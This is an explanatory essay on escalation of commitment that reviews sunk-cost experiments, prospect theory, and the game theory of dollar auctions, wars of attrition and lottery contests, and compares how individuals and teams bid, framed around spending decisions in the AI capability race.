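# Escalation of Commitment in Groups and Individuals, and the AI Race

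## What escalation of commitment means, and what counts as a group

Escalation of commitment means putting more money, time or effort into a losing course of action because of what has already gone into it, beyond what its prospects would justify. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw introduced the idea in 1976, in a paper called "Knee-deep in the big muddy", and researchers in management, economics, psychology and political science have worked on it since. Rice (2010) reviewed the whole literature in *Escalation of commitment behaviour* and counted twenty-seven names for it. The best known is probably the "Concorde fallacy", after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding when the evidence already suggested it would never make a profit. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, list other common examples, such as the Sydney Opera House,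 Denver International Airport and the Shoreham nuclear power plant in New York State.

Governments, boards and project committees made those decisions, but much of the experimental evidence comes from individuals filling in questionnaires. Rice also found considerable uncertainty in the field about which kinds of decision-maker escalate at all. It is therefore unclear whether groups escalate more or less than individuals. The answer matters because small groups of company leaders and ministers now make large spending decisions in the capability race, the competition to be first to build more powerful AI.

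### One project in numbers

Suppose a company starts building a machine that it expects to cost $10 million and bring in $14 million. After the company has spent $8 million, its engineers report that finishing will take another $6 million, and a rival releases something better. The company now sees one chance in four that the machine will still bring in $14 million, and three chances in four that it will bring in only $2 million. The expected revenue is now 0.25 × $14 million + 0.75 × $2 million = $5 million.

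The $8 million is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. Suppose S is the sunk cost, C is the cost of finishing and V is the expected income. If the company stops, it ends up at −S, a loss of $8 million. If it finishes, it ends up at V − C − S, which is 5 − 6 − 8, an expected loss of $9 million. S appears in both outcomes, so the decision depends only on V and C, and finishing adds an expected loss of $1 million. (Any money the company could get for the half-built machine would be a further reason to stop.) A company that finishes anyway, because it cannot bear to have wasted the $8 million, is escalating.

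If the expected income were $7 million instead, finishing would cut the total loss from $8 million to $7 million, so the company should finish the machine even though it should never have started it. Continuing a project that everyone involved knows will lose money overall is therefore not always escalation. Whether it is also depends on why the company continues. A firm that spends the $6 million because it simply misjudged the market has made a forecasting error. If it misjudged the market because it had already spent $8 million and wanted good news, it is escalating, but an outsider will have a hard time telling the two apart.

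### Staw's experiment and what became of it

Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to play the financial executive of a fictional company with falling profits. Some first chose which of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products, should get $10 million for research and development. They had ten years of figures to work from, and they wrote their names on each page of the case materials, a step that Barkett and colleagues describe as a way of reinforcing responsibility. Some of these students then learned that, five years later, their division had returned to profit while the other kept declining, and some learned the reverse. They then had $20 million to divide between the divisions as they liked. The remaining students made only this second decision, after reading that another financial officer had made the first.

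Students who had made the first choice themselves put more money back into the original division than students who had inherited the choice, even though who made it has no bearing on what the next dollar will earn. Bad news also raised the amount. Personal responsibility and bad news together raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects, the result that made the paper famous.

Later attempts to reproduce this have been less successful than the textbooks suggest. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, used Staw's case materials but changed the decision from research to advertising, and gave it to 79 business students, all in the responsible role. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, registered their plan in advance and ran Staw's full design online with 400 people.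 The table gives the share of the $20 million that responsible participants put back into their first choice. Staw's figures come from Armstrong and colleagues, as do those of Singer and Singer, who ran only the bad-news half of the design in the mid-1980s.

| Experiment | After bad news | After good news |
|---|---|---|
| Staw (1976) | 65% | 46% |
| Singer and Singer | 46% | not run |
| Armstrong and colleagues, first experiment | 58% | 59% |
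| Dhanda and colleagues | 42% | 57% |

Only Staw's students put clearly more into a failing division than into a thriving one. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven such comparisons, with 365 people in total. The supposed bias did not appear in five, and in the other two the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The effect of responsibility has replicated better than the effect of bad news. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, people who had made the failing choice themselves gave it $8.4 million, while people who had inherited it gave $7.0 million. After good news the gap was wider, $11.5 million against $9.0 million. This looks like attachment to one's own choice, whether it is going well or badly. The overall effect was close in size to Staw's (0.41 standard deviations, against his 0.49). But Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) gave a Polish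 translation of the task to 365 people and found no effect of responsibility. They had dropped the step in which participants justify their first choice in writing, which may have made participants feel less responsible for it.

In Staw's design, a division that disappoints has usually lost money too, though an investment can do worse than hoped and still be in profit. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, rebuilt the task under the standard protocols of experimental economics and separately varied whether the participant was responsible, whether the news was good or bad, and whether it came with a loss or a gain. People's reactions to bad news depended on whether it meant a financial loss and whether they had made the investment themselves. This suggests that the original result needs particular conditions, which may partly explain why it doesn't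 appear consistently.

The broadest summary, a 2012 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier work) by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, predates most of these replications. According to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* (Jackson, Howes and colleagues, 2018), it covered more than 160 studies, and there was strong evidence that people who have already spent more money or time escalate more. Escalation was also associated with responsibility for the first decision, expertise, confidence, anticipated regret and threat to the decider's ego, which was one of the strongest predictors. But pooling doesn't remove flaws in the underlying evidence. Journals have long preferred positive findings, and many of the experiments used imaginary money.

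Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) ran a cleaner test in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*. Participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for one that was plainly better. Twenty-three per cent kept the worse ticket, and the tendency to overvalue what one already owns accounted for only about a third of this. So a minority of people do honour sunk costs even when it can only hurt them. Bogdanov et al. (2026) describe a live dispute, following a run of failed replications, over whether mental effort produces the effect at all. Overall, individuals seem to have a modest average pull towards their own past choices and past spending. The stronger claim, that failure itself makes people spend more than success would, has poor support.

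### Two explanations

Staw's own explanation was self-justification. Someone who chose a project believed it would succeed, so stopping means admitting they were wrong. That is uncomfortable and may look bad to others, so they put in more money, hoping that success will vindicate the choice. If this explanation is right, we would expect the person who made the decision to escalate, but not a newcomer.

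The rival explanation comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of choice under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. In the machine example, if the reference point is the day the project began, stopping is a certain loss of $8 million, while finishing offers one chance in four of breaking even and three in four of losing $12 million. If the pain of a loss grows with its square root, the pain of stopping is √8, about 2.83, and the pain of finishing is 0.75 × √12, about 2.60. Finishing therefore feels better, even though it loses $1 million more on average.

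The decision depends partly on where the counting starts. Someone who treats the $8 million as gone and measures from today compares zero with a one-in-four chance of gaining $8 million and a three-in-four chance of losing $4 million, and turns the gamble down. It also depends on the shape of the curve. The square root is strongly curved, and with a straighter curve (a power above roughly 0.71) even someone counting from the start would stop.

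Prospect theory can explain escalation even by someone who didn't make the original decision, since a newcomer who takes over a project can still feel $8 million down. Two results support it, or at least suggest that self-justification isn't the full explanation. Morgan and Hansen (2006), in *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions*, found that once they removed differences in how the choices were worded, prospect theory predicted escalation better. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, found that managers can escalate on a new product without having taken part in the original decision. One way this happens is through inertia of belief, in which early optimism about a product persists despite bad sales figures. Martens and Orzen found effects of both loss and responsibility, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

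If self-justification drives escalation in groups, replacing the people who made the first decision should help, and spreading the blame over a committee might too. If the cause is instead a loss that everyone measures from the same starting point, committee members can feel that loss as strongly as a person deciding alone.

### When persistence is reasonable

Going on after bad news can be the right decision, for several reasons that have nothing to do with sunk costs. One is the chance to learn. Suppose $1 million of the remaining $6 million pays for a trial that will show whether the machine is a $14 million product or a $2 million one. If the news is good, the company spends the other $5 million and comes out $9 million ahead on that stage; otherwise, it stops. The expected gain is 0.25 × 9 − 1 = $1.25 million, so the company should pay for the trial, although committing the whole $6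 million at once would still be a mistake. For the first few months, an observer could not tell whether the company was acting sensibly or escalating.

Finishing a project also has value, and that value grows as the work goes on. If the machine will cost another $2 million to finish and is expected to bring in $5 million, the company should finish it however badly the project has gone. In real projects, a large sunk cost tends to come with a small remaining cost, so the fact that people persist more when they have spent more proves very little.

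Other people's opinions can also encourage escalation. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication in which 2,754 American adults rated decision-makers who either persisted or gave up. After a prior investment, those who persisted came across as more competent, warmer and more confident, and they received rewards for it. Without a prior investment, the pattern reversed. A manager who knows this may be rational in refusing to quit, because the manager gets the reward even though the project still loses money.

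The most ambitious defence of honouring sunk costs is that it provides stability. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) summarises work by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie, who propose that people often have no settled preference between two options, so they pick one and stick to it to keep their choices consistent over time. A company that reopens every close call creates confusion. The article's main example is Apple's Lisa, a $10,000 computer that flopped in 1983 but whose windows, icons and mouse went into the Macintosh a year later. The argument is sound for close calls, but the example is weaker because people rarely write about expensive flops that led nowhere. The argument also doesn't apply to the machine above, where one option is known to be $1 million worse.

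To separate escalation from all this, an experimenter has to hold future prospects constant and vary only the past. Participants need to know the odds and payoffs, and stopping has to be the better choice on those numbers. The experimenter then randomly assigns the earlier spending, or the responsibility for it, and makes sure that continuing brings no new information and no credit with an audience. The usual measure, as Schultze et al. (2012) describe it, is the difference in reinvestment between people who made the first decision and people who did not. Staw's task provides that comparison but leaves future prospects vague, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that his students could have defended putting the money in either division. Part of the difference may also reflect differing opinions, because the students who picked Consumer Products thought it the better bet, while some of those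 who inherited that choice would have picked the other division. The lottery swap in the experiment by Ronayne and colleagues avoids this problem, since one ticket was better whatever participants believed about the future.

Real decisions also come in series, and people respond as bad news accumulates. Jackson and colleagues took 110 students through five funding rounds on a failing radar project. An estimated 98 per cent carried on at the first chance to abandon it and 68 per cent at the fourth, with smaller sums along the way. That is still a high rate, although the money was imaginary and the students faced no penalty for being wrong.

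### Three kinds of group

People use "group" for arrangements that give their members quite different reasons to go on spending.

A unitary team is several people who make one joint decision and share its costs and gains equally. If three partners own the machine project in equal parts, finishing it costs each of them a third of the expected $1 million loss. Their incentives favor the same choice as a sole owner's would. If the team behaves differently from a single person, the cause must be how its members talk, reason and vote.

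In a contribution group, each member chooses how much to spend on a common contest, as allied states or the divisions of a firm might. Suppose each dollar adds $1.50 to the group's expected winnings, which three members share equally. The member who spends the dollar gets only 50 cents back, so a selfish member spends nothing, even though the group would profit. Based on incentives alone, such a group should spend less than one person with the same money at stake.

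A leader-led organisation pushes the other way, because one person or a few decide and many others bear most of the cost. If the chief executive owns 2 per cent of the company, her share of the expected loss from finishing the machine is $20,000. If stopping would cost her a $200,000 bonus, she gains by finishing, even without any bias. To outsiders, the company appears to be throwing good money after bad. The students in Staw's experiment were leaders of this sort, at least on paper, since the $20 million belonged to the company.

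### More than whom?

Whether groups escalate "more than individuals" also depends on which individual they are compared with. Suppose three people separately consider a failing project, and each can put in up to $10 million. One would put in nothing, one $2 million and one the full $10 million. They then meet and agree on $3 million. The group escalated less than its average member, who would have spent $4 million, but more than its median member, who would have spent $2 million. Compared with its best member, who would have spent nothing, the group wasted the whole $3 million.

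Each of these comparisons answers a different question. The average is what an owner should expect from handing the decision to one member picked at random. The median is roughly what a majority vote would produce with no discussion, provided the members differ only on how much to spend, so a gap between the group and its median member shows the effect of discussion. The best member is a much harder standard. Usually nobody knows beforehand who that is, and the best of several guesses will beat the average guess by luck alone, so a group can fall short of this standard without having done anything wrong. For a leader-led organisation, the most useful comparison may be with the same leader, given the same facts, spending her own money.

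## How the dollar auction and the war of attrition work

The half-built machine would lose money whatever the company's competitors did next. In a contest, though, the value of going on depends on whether a rival gives up, so a side that has already spent a lot may have a good reason to spend more. Economists study this with three simple contests in which the losers also pay: the dollar auction, the war of attrition and the lottery contest. They can calculate how much sensible players would spend in each one, and the amount is often large enough to look like escalation.

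### The dollar auction

In *The Dollar Auction game*, the economist Martin Shubik (1971) described an auction for a dollar bill in which the two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the highest gets the dollar. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only bidders, and bids rise in steps of 5 cents. Ana bids 5 cents, and Ben bids 10 for a possible profit of 90. If Ana stops now, she loses 5 cents, but if she bids 15 and Ben stops, she makes 85. So she bids, and Ben faces the same kind of choice. The table shows the lower bidder's choice at several points in the auction.

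| Own bid | Rival's bid | Result of quitting | Result if the next bid wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.10 | −$0.05 | +$0.85 |
| $0.50 | $0.55 | −$0.50 | +$0.40 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | −$0.95 | −$0.05 |
| $1.00 | $1.05 | −$1.00 | −$0.10 |
| $2.95 | $3.00 | −$2.95 | −$2.05 |

When the bids reach 50 and 55 cents, they add up to more than a dollar, so the auctioneer is certain to profit. When they reach 95 cents and $1.00, the lower bidder loses less by bidding $1.05 than by quitting, if that bid ends the auction. In every row, winning with the next bid beats quitting by 90 cents, because the next bid adds 10 cents to what the bidder owes and brings in a dollar. What the bidder has already bid makes no difference, just as the $8 million made no difference to whether the company should finish its machine.

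The table leaves out the chance that the rival will bid again. Another bid costs 10 cents, so it is worth making if the rival's chance of stopping is more than one in ten. Someone who puts that chance at one in five should bid again, whether the price is 10 cents or $10. A bidder can therefore go on for a very long time without making a sunk-cost error, and any mistake is in the estimate of the rival's chance of stopping.

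Setting a limit beforehand doesn't help much either. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) point out in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* that a bidder who planned to stop at 50 cents may change their mind on getting there, because the earlier bids are sunk and one more small raise could still win the dollar.

Shubik conjectured that rational bidders would, on average, pay more than a dollar. Ødegaard and Zheng checked this by working out the game's equilibria when bidders have unlimited money. In an equilibrium, no bidder can gain by changing only their own strategy. They found that average total payments never exceed the value of the prize, but that the game has infinitely many equilibria, which differ enormously in how much the bidders waste.

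In the cheapest equilibrium, somebody bids 5 cents and nobody answers, because everybody expects that answering would start a bidding war that would wipe out any gain. In the most wasteful equilibrium with two bidders, Ben answers Ana's 5 cents with probability 95 per cent, and from then on whoever is behind bids again with probability 90 per cent. The general formula for the second probability is 1 − 2δ/v, where δ is the size of a step and v the value of the prize. Because each bidder has a 10 per cent chance of quitting when behind, the rival just breaks even on another bid.

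Total payments in that equilibrium average $1, but the price goes past $1 in about 13 per cent of auctions, and the auctioneer collects more than $3 in 4 to 5 per cent. Ødegaard and Zheng therefore suggest that escalation in dollar auctions may be a coordination failure, in which the bidders can't agree on which equilibrium they are playing. If so, no psychological explanation is needed, although their argument doesn't rule one out.

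Real contests often have more than two sides, and a third bidder changes how the bidding goes. Ødegaard and Zheng (2022), in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, found equilibria in which the last-place bidder keeps trying to take the lead until the gap becomes too wide. Just before that point, the second-place bidder pauses to let the last-place bidder move ahead. Once two bidders have taken the top two places, all three can expect to do better if the contest continues like this than if the last-place bidder had dropped out and left the other two to fight.

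### O'Neill's solution

O'Neill (1986) found in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* that if both bidders have limited budgets and know each other's limits, they should never bid against each other.

The solution works backwards from the point where the money runs out. In units of 5 cents, the prize s is 20 and a budget b of $2.50 is 50. A bidder can't profit by raising their own bid by 20 units or more to win 20, so nobody will raise by more than 19.

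Suppose Ana has bid 31 units and Ben has bid less. If Ben bids anything below 50, Ana can raise her bid to 50 for another 19 units, and Ben can't top that. He can only prevent this by bidding 50 himself, which would cost him at least 20 more. So he quits, and a bid of 31 wins just as a bid of 50 does. By the same reasoning, a bid of 12 also wins, because it is 19 below 31. Subtracting another 19 would give a negative bid, so the chain ends at 12.

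Ana therefore opens with 12 units, or 60 cents, Ben stays silent, and she makes 40 cents. If she opened with 5 cents instead, Ben could bid 60 himself and she would have to quit. The general formula is

opening bid = ((b − 1) mod (s − 1)) + 1,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Here 49 divided by 19 leaves 11, and adding 1 gives 12.

O'Neill concluded that the dollar auction is not innately a trap, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that it exploits some irrationality in the bidders. But the result depends on the strong assumptions that both players know the budgets exactly, can't make deals or threats, and don't bid when indifferent between bidding and not bidding. The opening bid is very sensitive to the budget, even though nobody comes near spending it. If both players have $2.85, the formula gives an opening bid of 95 cents. If they have $2.90, it gives 5 cents. Bidders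 at a party are unlikely to know each other's budgets that precisely.

Unequal budgets can also decide who wins. *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2006) studies two bidders who take turns and know everything about each other. They don't get into a bidding war, and the winner depends on how much they can raise at a time. If they can only raise by the smallest step, the bidder with the larger budget wins immediately, even if the prize is worth more to the other bidder and both budgets far exceed its value. If they can jump to higher bids, as in O'Neill's model, the bidder who values the prize more usually wins, provided that bidder can afford to bid its full value.

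Escalation returns when other assumptions are dropped. Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues summarise two earlier results in *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*: Wolfgang Leininger showed that escalation can happen in equilibrium if players may choose their bids at random, and Gabrielle Demange showed the same if they are unsure of each other's strength. Spite can also cause escalation. In *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, Waniek, Niescieruk and colleagues considered a player who follows O'Neill's strategy without suspecting that the rival only wants to hurt them. Each has $2.50. The unsuspecting player opens with 60 cents and the spiteful one bids 65. The unsuspecting player then bids $1.55, which should make a rival who wants to profit drop out, but the spiteful one bids $2.50. Together they have paid $4.05 for a dollar. The unsuspecting player misjudged the rival's motives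 but made no sunk-cost error.

### The war of attrition

In a war of attrition, both sides lose resources for as long as the contest lasts, and the one that holds out longer wins the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to describe animals fighting over food or territory, and economists have since applied it to strikes, price wars and arms races. Neither side can jump ahead, as a bidder in the dollar auction can, because losses build up at a fixed rate.

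Suppose the prize is worth v to each side and each period of fighting costs each side c. In the symmetric equilibrium, both sides use the same strategy, and each quits with probability q in any one period, where q is assumed to be small.

Staying in for one more period costs c and wins v with probability q. If q × v were larger than c, staying would always be better and nobody would quit. If it were smaller, both would quit at once, and then either of them could win the prize almost for free by waiting a moment. So in equilibrium

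q × v = c, which gives q = c/v.

The contest ends when either side quits, which happens at a rate of 2c/v per period, so it lasts v/(2c) periods on average. Both sides pay c in each period, so total expected spending is 2c × v/(2c) = v. Each side wins half the time, so it wins v/2 and spends v/2 on average, for an expected gain of zero.

With a prize worth v = 100 and a cost of c = 1 per period, each side quits with a probability of 1 per cent in each period. On average, the contest lasts 50 periods and each side spends 50, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. About 13 per cent of contests go beyond 100 periods, by which point each side has spent more than the prize is worth. Neither side has made a mistake, because in period 101, as in period 1, one more period costs 1 and offers a 1 per cent chance of winning 100.

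The length of a fight is therefore poor evidence of escalation. Two rivals who each spend 150 on a prize worth 100 may have been unlucky, rather than unable to bear writing off their losses. To show escalation, an outsider would need to know that they went on when the chance of the other giving up no longer justified the cost, and that they did so because of what they had already spent.

The model also has equilibria that waste nothing. In *Wars of Attrition*, Levin (2004) notes that one side can quit at the start because the other never will. When the prize is worth more to one side, the symmetric equilibrium oddly favors the other side. This is because each side's quitting rate has to make its opponent indifferent between staying and quitting, so it depends on the opponent's prize. In Levin's example, a period costs 1 and the prize is worth 5 to one player and 10 to the other. The first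 quits at a rate of 1/10 and the second at a rate of 1/5, so the player who values the prize less wins two-thirds of the time. Levin suggests that it may be more realistic for that player to drop out immediately.

### Private information about costs

The model becomes more believable if each side knows its own cost of fighting, or its own value for the prize, but not its rival's. It makes little difference which of the two is hidden, because only the ratio of value to cost matters. A side with high costs now plans to quit early and a side with low costs plans to hold out, so the side with lower costs wins, and both can expect a gain on average.

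Suppose each side pays 1 per period, and the prize is worth anything from 0 to 100 to each, with every value equally likely. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, give the symmetric solution for this case. A side that values the prize at 50 should quit after about 19 periods, and a side that values it at 90 should quit after about 140. The second side should be ready to spend 140 on a prize worth 90 to it because most rivals will quit long before then, and its costs end when they do. On average, that side comes out about 40 ahead.

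A rival who is still in after 100 periods is probably a strong one, and is less likely to quit in the next period than earlier. In the example, the chance of quitting in the next period falls from 2 per cent, when sides with a value of 50 are giving up, to 1.1 per cent, when those with a value of 90 are. Escalation of commitment would produce the same pattern, since people would become less likely to stop the more they had spent. In this model, the chance falls only because the weaker sides have already left.

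The coordination problem remains when players have private information. Nalebuff and Riley proved that there is a range of equilibria, including some in which one class of competitor fights hard and the other nearly always gives way, even though the two differ only in a visible feature unrelated to the prize. If each side has a small chance of being a player who never quits, there is only one equilibrium. In Levin's version of that model, a weaker side that is rational has some chance of dropping out at the very start.

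### The lottery contest

In the dollar auction and the war of attrition, the side that spends more or waits longer always wins. In a lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and nobody gets the spending back. It fits lobbying or research, where the bigger spender can still lose.

If one side spends x and the other spends y on a prize worth v, the first can expect v × x/(x + y) − x. Its best choice is the point where one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of expected winnings, which is where

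v × y/(x + y)² = 1.

Both sides face the same problem, so x = y, and the equation becomes v/(4x) = 1, which means each side spends v/4. For a prize of 100, they spend 25 each and win half the time, so each expects to gain 25. If one of them raised its spending to 35, its chance of winning would rise to 58 per cent, but its expected gain would fall to about 23.

Two sides together spend half the value of the prize in this way, and more sides spend more. With n sides the total is v × (n − 1)/n, so five sides would spend 80 on a prize of 100. They would all be better off if everyone spent a tenth as much, since their chances would stay the same, but no side gains by cutting back alone. Everyone chooses once, so there is no earlier spending to justify and the waste can't come from sunk costs.

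### How individuals play

Shubik's own evidence came from parties. According to Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), a blog post that quotes his paper, he recommended a large crowd and a moment "when spirits are high", and wrote that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon". Even in the most wasteful equilibrium, rational bidders would collectively pay more than $3 in fewer than one auction in twenty. If his impression is right, his guests were overbidding, or spending more than the equilibrium predicts. But he kept no systematic record to confirm this, and a party is an unusual place to measure judgement.

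The psychologist Allan Teger later ran the auction with individuals in laboratories and classrooms, and attributed the bidding to a feeling of having invested too much to quit. The most extreme results come from J. Keith Murnighan's classes. *The Dollar Auction Game* (Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra, 2016) reports that when he auctioned a $20 bill to a class of seventy, the last two bidders kept bidding past $20 and the winner paid $54. In other classes, the winner paid $2,000. It is hard to find a belief about a rival that would justify bidding this much, but one could exist, because the arithmetic in the table is the same at any price.

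These cases show what can happen, but Murnighan himself presented them as extreme. Ødegaard and Zheng also mention that students may misunderstand the rules or doubt that the instructor will collect the money. Bidding has escalated less in other classroom and laboratory versions. Matteo Migheli found no escalation in an experiment with a coin, which Morone and colleagues also describe, although some participants were willing to pay more than the coin was worth. Migheli's explanation was that they enjoyed the glory of winning.

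Morone and colleagues ran auctions with real payments in Bari, Italy. Sixteen people played as individuals, in fixed pairs, for ten rounds, with a prize of one euro. Winners and losers both bid significantly more than they would in the equilibrium where one player bids the minimum and the other doesn't bid. Other equilibria allow far more bidding, so the gap doesn't prove that the bidders were irrational. But some of them said in a questionnaire that they had kept bidding to reduce their losses.

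Laboratory results for the other contests depend on the rules. *Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2008) lists ten earlier experiments on lottery contests, seven of which found significant overbidding. It also lists five on all-pay auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their own bid, and four of those found overbidding. In most of these experiments people chose their spending all at once, so a sunk-cost effect within the contest can't explain the overbidding there.

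Hörisch and Kirchkamp then ran wars of attrition with 238 participants in Mannheim. Two people competed for a prize of 100 points while a clock ran. Each knew their own cost per second, typically between 2.2 and 4.4 points, but not the other's. Bids were about 18 per cent below equilibrium and total spending about 21 per cent below, although Hörisch and Kirchkamp had expected overbidding. People who met a new opponent every round behaved like those who kept the same opponent for six rounds, so tacit cooperation is an unlikely explanation. Risk aversion is a better one, since people who dislike risk should quit earlier in this game.

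The comparison with a sealed version is better evidence about escalation. In that version, participants had to fix their limit in advance, and a computer immediately worked out the result. They also underbid, but by less, and total spending was only 11 per cent below equilibrium. If mounting costs drew people in, participants who watched their costs mount should have held out longer than those who decided beforehand, but if anything they gave up sooner.

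In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) ran another experiment, in which nearly 200 people played 20 rounds each. Two "firms" shared a market that was too small for both. Each earned 100 points a second until one left, and the survivor then earned 400. Their running costs were private and random, and were usually above 100, so both usually lost money while they shared the market. In the later rounds, the firm with higher costs left first in 76 per cent of pairs, and the one with lower costs in 18 per cent. In the remaining 6 per cent, time ran out. When the costs were far apart, the firm with higher costs left first almost every time. The median exit time exactly matched the equilibrium prediction.

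Oprea and colleagues also tested whether losses make people stay in longer. In half the sessions, players started with 25,000 points and paid their costs out of them. In the other half, they had no costs but gave up higher earnings outside the market for as long as they stayed. The choice was the same in money terms, and people left at about the same times. Prospect theory, which explains escalation by the pain of being below a starting point, would predict a difference.

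Some laboratory wars of attrition go less well. Oprea and colleagues cite an experiment by Marc Bilodeau and others in which three people who knew each other's costs waited for one of them to volunteer for a job that would benefit everyone. One particular person should have volunteered immediately, but did so only 41 per cent of the time. The participants in the market experiment also had advantages over Shubik's guests. They had read careful instructions and played at least ten rounds before the ones analysed, and nobody was watching to see who would back down.

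## Individuals, teams and rival groups in contest experiments

Most of the bidders in those experiments acted alone. In a company or a government, several people usually decide on a bid together or each contribute to a common effort. In experimental contests where the losers also pay, unitary teams, which make one joint decision, usually spend about as much as individuals and sometimes less. Contribution groups, whose members each choose how much to put in, spend far more.

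### Teams in the dollar auction

The closest comparison is the Bari experiment by Morone and colleagues, whose 16 individual bidders paid well above what they would have paid in the cheapest equilibrium. Another 32 people played the same auction in 16 teams of two. As with the individuals, each team faced the same opponent in every round. Every new bid restarted a 30-second clock, and when the clock ran out both sides owed their last bids. One round, chosen at random, counted for payment.

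The teams bid less than the individuals. Their median bid was lower in most rounds, among winners and losers alike, and the average difference was statistically significant. They still paid more than the one-cent minimum that would have won if the other side had stayed out.

The tests overstate how certain this result is. Each test treats the 80 bids per condition as independent, but they came from eight fixed pairs of opponents playing ten rounds each. Opponents who bid high in the first round will probably bid high in the second, so later bids add less information than bids from new people would. In the extreme case, where each pair repeats the same bids every round, the true margin of error is √10, or about 3.2, times as wide as the one the test assumes.

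The same researchers later enlarged the sample to 20 independent pairs per condition, and the teams again did better. They also checked whether fixed opponents had been taking turns to win cheaply, and found no sign of it. Inexperienced teams strayed about a third as far from the cheapest equilibrium as inexperienced individuals did, but by the final rounds the individuals had almost caught up. So the second person seems mainly to help the team recognise the trap sooner. We can't tell from the bids whether teams also care less about money they have already committed, which would be a more interesting result for escalation.

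### Teams in lottery contests

Sheremeta and Zhang (2009), in *Can Groups Solve the Problem of Over-Bidding in Contests?*, ran lottery contests with individuals and with two-person teams whose members could chat before bidding. Four teams competed for each prize. In equilibrium, four contestants together spend three-quarters of the prize, so if each bids a third more than the equilibrium amount, their bids add up to the full prize. The individuals overbid and lost substantial sums. The teams bid 25 per cent less than the individuals, their bids varied less, and they earned more.

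We would expect some of this from averaging, because a team that splits the difference between two opinions will make fewer extreme bids. But splitting the difference does not lower the average bid, so the 25 per cent reduction needs another explanation. Sheremeta and Zhang offer two. The first is that teams also made safer choices in a separate set of simple gambles, and people who dislike risk tend to bid less. The second, which they consider more important, is that the teams learned to bid less by talking and negotiating.

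Bruner, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Thinking in Contests*, studied the messages team members send each other. They had 188 students at Appalachian State University bid for a prize of 8 tokens, first alone and then in pairs. The equilibrium bid was 2 tokens both times, because each member of a pair paid the full team bid and received 8 tokens if the team won. In the team contest, each member sent the other a suggested bid and a message explaining it. Both then entered a final bid, and the computer picked one of the two at random.

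The students bid 4.01 tokens on average when alone, suggested 3.97 to their partners, and entered 3.80 after reading their partner's message. Exchanging messages therefore cut the average bid by only about 5 per cent, and the pairs overbid nearly as much as the individuals. Two sides that each bid 4 tokens for a prize of 8 expect to gain nothing, whereas at the equilibrium each would expect to gain 2. One message, with no past results to review, may give a team little chance to learn, which could explain why this experiment found so little of the improvement that Sheremeta and Zhang reported.

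Two research assistants then sorted the messages by content. One classed 22 of them as being about winning with little regard for the cost, and the other classed 29 that way. The people who wrote these messages suggested bids about 2.4 tokens higher than the others, after allowing for their beliefs about the other team, their attitudes to risk and their scores on a reasoning test. This difference is larger than the entire equilibrium bid. They had also bid about 1.9 tokens more when they were alone, before they had a partner. Members who wrote mainly about limiting losses suggested bids about 1.5 tokens lower.

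This suggests that some people bring a taste for winning into the team. The team's decision then depends on whether the partner emphasizes the costs or goes along. Classifying messages is subjective, though, and the assistants agreed only moderately on this category.

### Auctions in which only the winner pays

Teams look worse in some ordinary auctions, where a bidder who drops out owes nothing. Sutter, Kocher and Strauß (2007), in *Individuals and teams in UMTS-license auctions*, copied some features of Britain's 2000 sale of mobile-phone licences, in which companies used teams to work out their bids. Four bidders competed for two licences while the price rose, and a bidder who left could not return. A licence had a base value between 1,000 and 1,500 points, but nobody knew it exactly. Each bidder had a private estimate of it, which could be up to 200 points too high or too low, plus a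 known private bonus or penalty.

Individuals bid in ten markets, and teams of three bid in another ten. Team members sat together and could talk for as long as they liked, and each earned what an individual would have earned from the same bids. The two sets of markets used the same values and estimates and differed only in who was bidding.

All four bidders stayed in for an average of 2.02 rounds when they were teams and 1.51 when they were individuals. Teams paid an average of 1,247 points for a licence, and individuals 1,193. The gap is only about 4 per cent, but profit margins were also thin. Over the 15 auctions, the teams' average profit fell from 130 points to a loss of 6, while the individuals' fell from 148 to 83. Teams' last bids exceeded their own estimates of the licence's value in 36 per cent of cases, against 26 per cent for individuals. Experience did not help the teams here,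 although it had in Bari.

Sutter and colleagues listened to some of the discussions and noticed that teams talked much more about how to win than about what price to pay. This is casual observation, but it fits the messages that Bruner and colleagues collected. The result was good for the auctioneer, and the licences went more often to the bidders who valued them most. The teams made a mistake, but it did not involve sunk costs, because a team could leave at any point without paying.

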